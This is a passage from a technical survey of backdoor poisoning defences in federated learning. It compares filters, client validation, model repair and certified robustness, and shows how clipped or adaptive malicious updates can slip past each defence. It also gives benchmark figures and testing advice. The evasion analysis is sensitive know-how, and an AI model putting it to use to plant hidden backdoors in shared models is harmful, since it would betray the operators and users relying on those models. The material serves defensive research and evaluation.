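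Their only backdoor test used malicious updates multiplied by the number of clients. Attack success was at most 3% on six datasets, but the rescaling in the formula cancels any such multiplication, so the test provides no evidence about clipped updates. Later results with unscaled updates are much worse. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success under FLTrust of 84.8% for a complete trigger and 46.7% for a split one on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues measured lower rates, with fewer attackers per round.

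The trusted examples must also resemble the clients' data. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the method still worked when 60% of the trusted images came from one class, instead of the expected 10%. At 80%, the model's error rate was 90%, no better than guessing.

### Counting signs

Robust learning rate needs no trusted data. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, have the server compare how many updates push each parameter up and how many push it down. If the difference reaches a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it applies the change in reverse:

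$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a 7–3 split passes, but on a 6–4 split the server moves the parameter the other way. The idea is that a few attackers cannot reach the threshold for parameters that only the backdoor uses, so the server undoes whatever they add.

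Each vote counts only the sign of a change, so an attacker can shrink an update without losing votes. Two attackers among the ten clients can turn a 5–3 split among the honest clients into 7–3, so a change that would have failed passes. They can also turn a 6–2 split into 6–4, which usually makes the server move the parameter against the honest majority's vote.

Honest clients with non-IID data often disagree too, and the server then reverses useful changes. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On IID data, it reduced average attack success from 61.7% to 2.9%, but clean accuracy without an attack fell from 89.5% to 79.2%. With non-IID data, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 59.9%. On CIFAR-100, some backdoors still succeeded more than 99% of the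 time.

Xu and colleagues overstate one weakness of the rule. They report that under the rule, the model correctly classified an average of only 35.9% of triggered images on identically distributed CIFAR-10, about 50 points lower than with their own defence. But the six results in their table average 75.3%, so the gap is about 10 points. The 35.9% matches the figure for undefended averaging, which suggests a copying error.

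### Direction alignment inspection

The defence that Xu and colleagues propose, AlignIns, combines an overall direction check with a sign check:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model.
2. It finds the majority sign for each parameter across all updates.
3. For each update, it takes the 30% of parameters that changed most and computes the share whose signs match the majority.
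4. It discards an update if either number is more than one standard deviation from the median of all clients.
5. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

The method needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the number of attackers, but the server must see individual updates. Processing took 0.13 seconds per round in the published test.

With four attackers among 20 clients, average attack success was 2.2% on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data and 1.8% with non-IID data. Clean accuracy was about one percentage point below plain averaging. In a larger test where the server picked 20 of 100 clients per round, attack success stayed below 2%, while FoolsGold almost always failed to block the backdoor. An attack with an optimised trigger succeeded 2% to 5% of the time, compared with at least 93% without a defence. These are among the best recent results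 for a filter that inspects updates, though they come from the team that designed it.

The test results are less reassuring for attacks that clip their own updates. On non-IID CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor attack still succeeded 47.0% of the time when the server used both direction checks but not the final clipping. Adding the clipping reduced this to 1.7%, but clipping doesn't change updates that attackers have already kept within the median length. Training within that limit would also weaken the backdoor, so the attack might succeed less than 47% of the time. Even so, most of the protection in this test came from a step that attackers can anticipate.

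Xu and colleagues tested an attack that limits the length of its updates, and it succeeded only 2.3% of the time. However, they set the limit on CIFAR-10 at a tenth of the global model's length, without reference to the length of honest updates. If a model has length 100 and honest updates have length 2, this limit allows malicious updates of length 10, five times as long as honest ones.

The cut-offs are also hard to choose. With the same length-limited attack, tightening the cosine cut-off from 1.0 to 0.5 standard deviations raised attack success from 2.3% to 63.6%, although the paper describes the effect of stricter filtering as slight. Loosening both cut-offs to 2.0 raised it to 81.3%. An operator who does not know the backdoor cannot measure attack success to find the good setting. The default can also exclude many honest clients. If their scores followed a normal distribution, each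 check would discard about 32% of them, and two independent checks would together discard about 53%.

To pass, an attacker's update needs ordinary values for two measures, its cosine similarity to the global model and its sign agreement with the majority. The attacker knows the global model, so it can compute the cosine exactly, and it can estimate typical values by training honestly. In one adaptive test, the attackers matched the majority sign everywhere, and the server flagged them because perfect agreement is unusual. Attackers who aimed for typical agreement would not stand out in this way.

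The accompanying theorem provides little reassurance. It requires fewer than a third of clients to be malicious, and its upper bound on the distance between the result and the honest average is at least 2.8 times the clipping length. The result's length never exceeds the clipping length, so if the honest average's doesn't either, the two are at most twice the clipping length apart even without the theorem.

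### Clustering, clipping and noise

In FLAME, the 2022 defence mentioned earlier, the server computes the cosine between every pair of updates, clusters the updates with the HDBSCAN algorithm, and keeps only the majority group. It then clips those updates to their median length and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that length to disrupt any remaining backdoor.

FLAME needs an honest majority and access to individual updates, but no trusted data. Like FoolsGold, it compares every pair of clients, which takes little computation for 20 organisations but a lot for many thousands of devices per round.

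FLAME's results depend heavily on the attack. In the comparison by Gai and colleagues, a complete trigger succeeded 3.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Those attackers did not adjust their updates to the defence. When the attackers in Yang and colleagues' work did so, they got backdoors past FLAME with only 2% of clients malicious.

A clipped attack can pass the first two of the three steps. If its update is close enough in direction to the majority, the server groups it with them, and if it is no longer than the median, the server does not shorten it. The third step, adding noise, offers limited protection because the operator has to keep the noise small to preserve ordinary accuracy.

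### Letting clients test the model

The server can ignore individual updates and check the model they produce. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen clients test each new global model on their private data and vote on whether to keep it. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

Each validating client receives the new model and a series of recently accepted ones. For every class, the client measures how often each model misclassifies examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. The client then checks whether the latest change in these error rates is unusual compared with earlier changes. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server returns to the previous version.

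Andreina and colleagues had ten clients check the model each round and rejected it if at least five voted against it. On CIFAR-10, the attacker made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. Using a history of 20 rounds, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server testing the model alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19%, so the clients' more varied data helped.

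An operator has to choose the length of the history without knowing the attack. On handwritten characters, the defence missed every attack with a history of ten rounds and caught them all with 20. This task was also easy in one respect, because the attacker mislabelled an entire class and any validator with examples of that class could see the damage.

An attacker who knew the method trained the backdoor to leave error rates on the attacker's own data unchanged. When the server and the clients both voted, they still caught every attempt. The reported miss rates are multiples of one-ninth, so there were probably nine attempts per setting. If so, the true miss rate could still be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level.

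All these attacks replaced the model in a single round. A clipped attack changes it gradually, so no single round has to cause an unusual jump in errors, and the history of accepted models soon includes partly poisoned ones. A trigger that never occurs in clients' data may not change their error rates. Andreina and colleagues designed their error test for backdoors on natural features and expect other kinds of backdoor to need other tests.

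Malicious clients can also vote. Some honest validators misjudge the model because they have too little relevant data, so the defence works only if at most three of the ten validators are malicious. A random group of ten exceeds this limit about 1% of the time if 10% of a large population is malicious, and about 12% of the time if 20% is.

Validators also need bandwidth. To check twenty models of 10 megabytes each, a validator must download about 200 megabytes, or an estimated 20 with compression. An organisation can easily handle this, but it may be too much for a phone with limited data.

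### Inspecting internal activity

Two models can have similar parameters but process the same input differently. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) run 64 reference examples through each client's model and compare the internal representations (the values in the hidden layers). Their defence, FeRA, assumes that a backdoor has to respond reliably to its trigger over many rounds, and that this makes a backdoored model's representations vary less than those of honest clients' models. They call their measures of this variation "attention", but the measures are unrelated to the trainable attention layers in language models.

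FeRA uses one filter to flag clients whose representations vary little, whose direction score is low and who closely resemble other clients. A second filter flags unusually large updates. Obioma and colleagues evaluated FeRA with six datasets and nine attacks, and report an average attack success rate of about 1.67% on non-IID data. The server needs access to each client's model so that it can run reference examples through it. These examples don't have to come from the same distribution as the clients' data.

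Clipping avoids FeRA's filter for large updates. The other filter flags an update only if it shows all three signs, so an attacker needs to avoid only one. A lone attacker has no accomplices whose updates could resemble its own, and colluding attackers can train their models to differ, as Cerberus Poisoning tries to do. Obioma and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot satisfy several different measures at once without weakening the backdoor. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested with attacks designed against all of FeRA's measures.

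### Repairing the model

Repair acts on the combined model, so it does not matter how the malicious updates passed the filter or whether the server could see them. Established methods include pruning and distillation. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that some of them serve only the backdoor, and usually ends with a little retraining. Distillation trains the model to imitate a cleaner "teacher" model.

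Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger by looking for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any input to class $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\ y\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ sets which pixels change, and $p$ sets their new values. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target. The server can then retrain the model to classify images correctly when they carry that patch.

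All three methods usually need clean data, which a server may not have, and they have weaknesses that a clipped attack can exploit. Training a backdoor within per-parameter limits spreads it over many parameters, which presumably leaves fewer neurons for pruning to target. Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, and in the tests by Lian and colleagues it did much worse when the trigger's pieces were in the four corners of the image.

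#### CLIP-Fed

Gai and colleagues propose CLIP-Fed, a method that is named after the model CLIP and is unrelated to clipping. CLIP was trained on pairs of images and texts and can classify pictures from written class names. Because this training was separate from the federated training, CLIP does not contain the attacker's backdoor and can serve as a teacher.

The server first uses generative models to make its own images from descriptions such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. It adds noise at the image frequencies that visible triggers disturb most. In each round it clusters the clients' models and averages the majority group, much as FLAME does. It then retrains the global model on the generated images so that its internal features match CLIP's features for the same class. Finally, it trains the model's outputs to match CLIP's by minimising

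$$\ell_{\text{class}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{CLIP}}\,\|\,p_{\text{global}}\big)$$

where the second term measures how far the two models' predicted probabilities differ. These are the attack success rates from the main comparison, with clean accuracy for the complete trigger on CIFAR-10 in the last column:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, complete trigger (%) | CIFAR-10, split trigger (%) | CIFAR-100, complete trigger (%) | CIFAR-100, split trigger (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
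|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 91.7 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 78.9 |
| FoolsGold | 83.9 | 56.3 | 88.8 | 95.2 | 72.7 |
| FLTrust | 84.8 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 73.5 |
| FLAME | 3.6 | 4.2 | 38.0 | 0.6 | 70.8 |
| CLIP-Fed | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 81.5 |

CLIP-Fed is the only defence here that improved clean accuracy, probably because CLIP can already recognise everyday objects such as frogs and aeroplanes. The method may therefore not help with loan records or a keyboard's next-word prediction. Clients do no extra work, but the server has to retrain the model every round.

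Most of the attacks tested were simple. Two others, which target particular layers of the network, succeeded less than 20% of the time even without a defence, so stopping them is weak evidence that the method works. Gai and colleagues describe their tests with different trigger sizes and shares of poisoned data as adaptive, but they report no attack that clips its updates or tunes its trigger against CLIP's guidance. They tested the method without each of the two repair steps but not without clustering, so it is unclear how well the repair would work alone under secure aggregation, where clustering is impossible.

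### What a certificate covers

*CRFL* (2021) offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a detector. After averaging, the server clips the norm of the global model's parameters and adds Gaussian noise to them. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and returns the class that most of them predict. The server can do all of this without access to individual updates.

A simplified calculation shows why voting helps. Suppose poisoning moves the final model by a distance $D$, and the noise in each parameter has standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a noisy copy chooses a given class can then change by at most

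$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

If $D$ is half of $\sigma$, the share of noisy copies that choose a given class can differ by at most 19.7 percentage points between the clean and poisoned models. When 70% of the clean model's noisy copies choose the correct class, at least 50.3% of the poisoned model's copies must still choose it, so the vote does not change. CRFL's actual bound also accounts for the noise through later rounds of honest training, which can make the two models harder to tell apart.

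The certificate applies to one test input at a time. It guarantees that the smoothed model gives the same answer as it would have given without poisoned training data, provided that the attackers changed their training examples by less than a calculated limit. The method measures this change as a Euclidean length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the four-bar trigger on digits, which turns 16 black pixels white, has length 4, and a single bar has length 2. The limit shrinks when there are more attackers, or when they poison more examples or scale up their updates. It grows with more noise and with more honest rounds after the attack.

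The attacker in the theorem is much more limited than one who clips parameters. Malicious clients act in only one round, train on poisoned examples by the ordinary procedure, and may then scale the result. They do not return every round, clip parameters or add evasion penalties to the training loss. The proof also assumes a convex loss, and the experiments used logistic regression, not deep networks.

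The noise needed for a large network would be hard to tolerate. In the earlier example with 30 clients and a length limit of 3, one attacker could move the model by 0.1 in a round. For the 70% vote to hold under the simplified calculation, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.2. In a model with a million parameters, this noise has a length of about 200, while most honest updates had length 2 or less. Honest rounds after an attack reduce the noise required, but there are few of them if the attacker keeps attacking.

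An attack can succeed even when the certificate is valid. If a tuned trigger fools a model trained without attackers, the certified model can give the same wrong answer and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Choosing by deployment

Every deployment should limit the length of updates, because this stops model replacement and adds little overhead. Cryptographic proofs can enforce the limit when updates are hidden. The best second defence depends mainly on whether the server can see individual updates. If it can, direction alignment inspection has the best recent results among filters that need no trusted data, although operators need to test its cut-offs on their own task. If the server can't see individual updates, the second defence can only check the combined model.

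Trusted data seem more useful for repairing the model than for weighting clients, given FLTrust's recent results against unscaled backdoors. For everyday images, an outside model such as CLIP may replace some of the trusted data. The combinations in this table are judgements based on separate tests, since none of these papers evaluates a whole combination.

| Clients | Trusted data | Individual updates | Defences to combine with a length limit | How a clipped attack may still pass |
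|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few known organisations | Yes | Visible | Direction alignment inspection, then repair | Typical signs and cosine, with a trigger that repair misses |
| A few known organisations | No | Visible | Direction alignment inspection and client validation | Typical signs and cosine, with little effect on clean errors |
| A few known organisations | Yes | Hidden | Client validation, then repair | Small steps over many rounds, with a large or scattered trigger |
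| A few known organisations | No | Hidden | Client validation | Small steps that leave clean errors unchanged |
| Millions of devices | Yes | Visible | Direction alignment inspection and a little noise, then repair | Typical signs and cosine; tests covered only 100 clients |
| Millions of devices | No | Visible | Direction alignment inspection and a little noise | The same, with no repair afterwards |
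| Millions of devices | Yes | Hidden | A little noise, then repair | A rare or tuned trigger that needs only a small change to the model |
| Millions of devices | No | Hidden | A little noise, and validation by devices that can afford the download | Small steps, or too many malicious validators |

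## Testing a defence against attackers who know its limits

The studies behind these recommendations test each defence separately, so an operator who combines defences has to test the combination on their own task. The order of the steps matters because a tester who adjusts the defence after seeing the attacks learns only how well it stops those attacks.

1. Fix the threat. Decide how many clients the attacker controls, how the server selects clients, what the attacker knows, and what success rate would count as a failure of the defence.
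2. Measure honest variation. Train with honest clients only, and record the lengths and directions of their updates and the spread of each parameter.
3. Set the defence. Choose its limits from the honest runs, then leave them alone.
4. Attack the defence. Tell the attackers the rule and its exact limits, and let them train within those limits.
5. Remove the attackers. Continue training with honest clients only, and measure again.

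Researchers describing the threat should state whether malicious clients share their training data. Dao and colleagues found that sharing data affected Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last. Malicious clients with different data push the model in different directions.

Testers should measure how much honest updates vary while the defence is running, because the defence changes the global model and therefore the updates that follow. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues ran each defence for 300 rounds without attackers before starting an attack. The length of honest updates also varies greatly between networks. In the experiments of Lian and colleagues, the median length was 0.14 for a small network trained on digits and 6.3 for VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, so a length limit set for VGG-11 would be more than 40 times too loose for the digit network.

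In the fourth step, the tester should also run the same clipped attack against plain averaging. If the attack fails there too, the test doesn't show that the defence stopped it. If the trigger is optimised, the tester should also try it on the control described earlier, a model trained without attackers. Dao and colleagues report that the optimised trigger in the IBA attack succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers began poisoning their models.

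### Why oversized updates are the wrong test

Server-side clipping shortens every update above the limit $M$ to length $M$, so an attack boosted a hundredfold is no harder for this defence than one boosted tenfold when both exceed $M$. A filter that discards long updates blocks both, whatever backdoor they contain.

An attacker who knows the limit $M$ can keep an update within it, so the server applies the update in full. The attack's success then depends on what the attacker can plant within that limit, which a test with oversized updates does not measure.

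Dao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack can change the ranking of defences. They tested a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Malicious clients either took part in only one round and scaled their updates, or submitted unscaled updates whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. The figures are average attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack period:

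| Defence | Scaled updates (%) | Unscaled updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 |
| Length limit | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| Geometric median | 23.3 | 81.0 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 |

The trimmed mean looks almost perfect against scaled updates but does worse than plain averaging against unscaled ones. Krum shows the opposite pattern. Dao and colleagues attribute its weakness against scaled updates to the malicious updates lying close to one another, since Krum selects updates that are close to others.

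Part of the difference comes from repetition, since the unscaled attack lasted much longer. These attackers also did not know the aggregation rule, so the right-hand column may underestimate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

### How often attackers take part

Suppose an attacker controls 4 of 100 clients and the server selects 10 at random each round. A round then has 0.4 malicious clients on average. The chance that it has none is

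$$\binom{96}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.65$$

so about 35% of rounds have at least one. In 200 rounds, we can expect about 130 with no attacker, 60 with one and 10 with two or more. These rounds bring 80 malicious updates on average, though the number typically varies by about 8 from run to run.

Four attackers who take part in every round also deliver 80 updates, but in only 20 rounds. The server receives 120 honest updates during this attack, compared with about 1,920 under random selection, so there are fewer honest updates that can overwrite the backdoor.

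The attackers' share of a round also differs. According to the large-group formula for the clamp, one attacker among ten clients can move a median by about 0.14 standard deviations, while four can move it by about 0.97. Four attackers also exceed the limit in Krum's proof, which holds for at most three among ten clients.

Lian and colleagues ran both schedules without a defence. These are the average success rates for four attackers using the full trigger:

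| Dataset and network | Random, end of attack (%) | Random, 100 honest rounds later (%) | Forced, end of attack (%) | Forced, 100 honest rounds later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 35.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 94.4 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 43.7 |

Forced participation produced a backdoor that was stronger at first but faded faster. This may be because a backdoor planted over 200 rounds has to survive honest training from the start. A test that uses only forced participation could therefore overestimate the immediate danger and underestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

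*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) warns against claiming practical robustness based only on tests with idealised participation. A defence that stops a stronger attack may still fail to stop a weaker one. FoolsGold, for instance, may catch four similar attackers but miss a lone one.

### What to record

Lian and colleagues offer a checklist for tests with several malicious clients. The table combines it with round-by-round success rates and a count of rejected honest updates, both of which Dao and colleagues use:

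| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Malicious updates in each round, their weight and the number of poisoned examples | Whether a stronger attack simply had more resources |
| Results for the full trigger with the same attackers | Whether splitting the trigger helped |
| Trigger layout and the malicious clients' training settings | Whether the result depends on one particular set-up |
| Clean accuracy whenever attack success is measured | Whether anyone would deploy the model |
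| Attack success in every round | Swings that a final figure would miss |
| Malicious updates accepted and honest updates rejected | Whether the defence removed the right clients |
| Results for each random seed | Runs in which the backdoor failed |
| Success after honest-only rounds | Whether the backdoor lasts |
| Success of single trigger pieces and smaller combinations | Whether a smaller trigger still works |

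For filters that inspect individual updates, the checklist also calls for a test against colluding attackers who shorten their updates while preserving the sum.

Few published tests meet these requirements. Lian and colleagues audited fifteen papers from 2021 to 2025, eleven proposing defences and four proposing attacks. Besides the omissions mentioned earlier, only one paper states whether the malicious updates were scaled. Only one deliberately includes a full-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, though three others happen to include one.

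The reported attacker shares range from 1 client in 100 to 6 in 10. At 6 in 10, attackers outnumber honest clients, and the guarantees for the median and Krum no longer apply. The papers on FLAME and direction alignment inspection are among those that don't report how often the attackers took part, and the FLAME paper also omits the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues chose the fifteen papers for their prominence, so the audit doesn't show how common these omissions are across the field.

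### Errors and the signs they leave

Tuning only one side of a comparison makes that side look better. Lian and colleagues' training settings at first favoured the full trigger over the split one, and a team that tunes its defence but not the attacks against it creates the same bias. One warning sign is that a sophisticated attack does worse than a simple one. In Lian and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a single attacker using Neurotoxin ended 8.3 percentage points behind an ordinary single attacker, though they caution that their version of Neurotoxin may be weaker than the original.

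Tests that use only IID data make honest updates unusually similar, so malicious ones are easier to detect. A defence tested this way may reject far more honest clients in practice than in its published tests.

Averages can hide runs in which the backdoor failed. On MNIST, the split trigger's average success rate was 36.0% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points. Two runs near 90% and three near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. When the standard deviation exceeds the average, the individual results are worth checking.

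A high success rate while poisoning continues is not evidence that a backdoor will persist after poisoning stops. Of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues surveyed, twelve report no rounds with only honest clients, so their results cannot show how long the backdoor lasts after the last malicious update.

#### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store running averages of the mean and variance of their inputs. These statistics are sent with the model but are not learned by gradient descent, and their values can be much larger than the changes in parameters. If a defence treats them as parameters, they may largely determine the length or direction it computes for an update. Adding noise to them can also make a stored variance negative, which is not a valid value.

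Lian and colleagues made this error in their first experiments, and several signs pointed to it. All 20 runs of FLAME with ResNet-18 stopped after six to eight rounds because the model produced invalid numbers. A noise level of 0.001 cut clean accuracy by 19.9 points before the correction and by 2.1 points after it. In a later check with VGG-11, they found negative variances after 14 rounds.

Their correction leaves the statistics out of the defence's calculations and averages them over the accepted clients. No filter therefore checks the statistics, so an adaptive test should let attackers change them too.

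#### Errors in attack code

Dao and colleagues found that most attacks they reviewed add the trigger after the image has been rescaled for the network, but a real attacker has to change the image before that step. The official code for A3FL, the optimised-trigger attack discussed earlier, also allows pixel values that no valid image could have. Correcting this made the attack much less effective. Other teams that test A3FL with the official code repeat the error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

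The same review found that Neurotoxin's code trains and tests the backdoor on the same data. The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculates distances inside a defence, which makes that defence look worse.

### Results under common settings

*BackFed* gives the most direct comparison of backdoor defences. Dao and colleagues made 10% of clients malicious and let the server select clients at random. On CIFAR-10, the A3FL attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against six of the eight aggregation rules in the earlier table. It succeeded 31.9% of the time against Krum and 64.5% against robust learning rate. The IBA attack succeeded 100% of the time against every rule except robust learning rate, where it succeeded 60.8% of the time.

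The results for robust learning rate also show why testers need success rates for every round. With a fixed trigger, average success was 11.3% at the end of the attack, although success had reached 100% at some point. After the attackers left, the backdoor's reported lifespan above 50% success was 97 rounds. The rate must have swung widely, so a single final measurement could have made the defence look excellent or useless.

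For defences that discard updates, the benchmark also reports precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that are flagged. Against the fixed trigger, FLAME had a precision of 4.1% and a recall of 11.5%. Since at least a tenth of the updates in any attacked round were malicious, flagging clients at random would have given better precision. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Gai and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 3.6% for a complete trigger under FLAME on the same dataset, so FLAME's performance depends heavily on the set-up.

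Multi-Krum did much better, with precision and recall both at 83.0% and an attack success rate of 12.2%. But the benchmark gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which no operator would know.

Dao and colleagues' figures show that one detector, BackdoorIndicator, worked against A3FL, although they conclude that A3FL and IBA defeat every detector. BackdoorIndicator, which uses test tasks built from unusual data, flagged 93.5% of A3FL's malicious updates and reduced the attack's success rate to 17.2%, but only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Against IBA, it flagged 99.3% of malicious updates, yet the trigger still succeeded every time. This fits the finding that IBA's trigger often works without poisoning, and it means that a detector can catch nearly all malicious updates without lowering the success rate.

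*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 15 attacks with 17 defences in 2,040 settings, with both IID and non-IID data. All clients take part in every round, so the benchmark does not test what happens when attackers are often absent. It includes the clamp from *A Little Is Enough*, but as an attack on accuracy, not as a backdoor. The clamp was among the strongest attacks at reducing accuracy on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

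MNIST may give a misleading picture of a defence. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only this dataset, which they call intrinsically robust, and about 40% tested only simplistic attacks. They re-examined three defences and found that these choices had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

### How many attackers are realistic

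The shares of malicious clients in these benchmarks are far higher than some researchers consider plausible. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers could poison the data of at most about 0.1% of clients in a large deployment of phones. It puts the limit at 0.01% for attackers who manipulate updates directly, as clipping requires.

The argument is that controlling many clients would be expensive and difficult. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of clients. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at an estimated $25 each. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.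 An insider at the app's developer might reach a larger share of clients, but would probably control the server too.

The argument depends on the operator being able to prevent fake clients. If an attacker can use one computer to pose as thousands of phones, the cost per client falls and the limits no longer hold.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that try to lower accuracy, not backdoors. With 1% of clients compromised and a robust rule on the server, these attacks usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients manipulating updates, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. The researchers describe averaging as highly robust, which overstates its robustness given the ten-point loss. These results provide little evidence about backdoors, which need not lower accuracy.

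Some evidence suggests that a backdoor can succeed when 0.01% of clients are attackers. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, 8 attackers among 80,000 clients reached 50% backdoor accuracy. But they scaled their updates and faced no defence, so the result does not apply to clipped attacks.

Lai and colleagues object that averages over all clients hide serious harm to a few. They report that with 0.5% of clients compromised, their attack planted a backdoor in the models of 15% of honest clients, with a success rate above 70% under robust training. Operators should therefore look at results for individual clients, especially if each client adapts the global model to its own data. However, 0.5% is 50 times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for such attacks. In a simulation with 5,600 clients, 0.01% would be less than one client.

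Attackers also find it harder to collude when few clients are malicious. If 0.01% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 1,000 clients per round, it will pick an attacker about once every ten rounds and two or more in about one round in 200. Attackers can still pool data beforehand to estimate the benign range, but they can rarely divide a boosted update among themselves.

A single compromised client is a larger share of the total when only a few organisations train a model together. With ten banks, it is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a compromise unlikely because these organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. These safeguards make an attack less likely but do not reduce its effect if one occurs.

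A test for such a group should therefore start with one malicious member. For phones, testers can, without simulating millions of clients, reproduce how often attackers appear and how little weight each one has. They can then raise the share of attackers to 0.1%, 1% and 10% to find where the defence fails.
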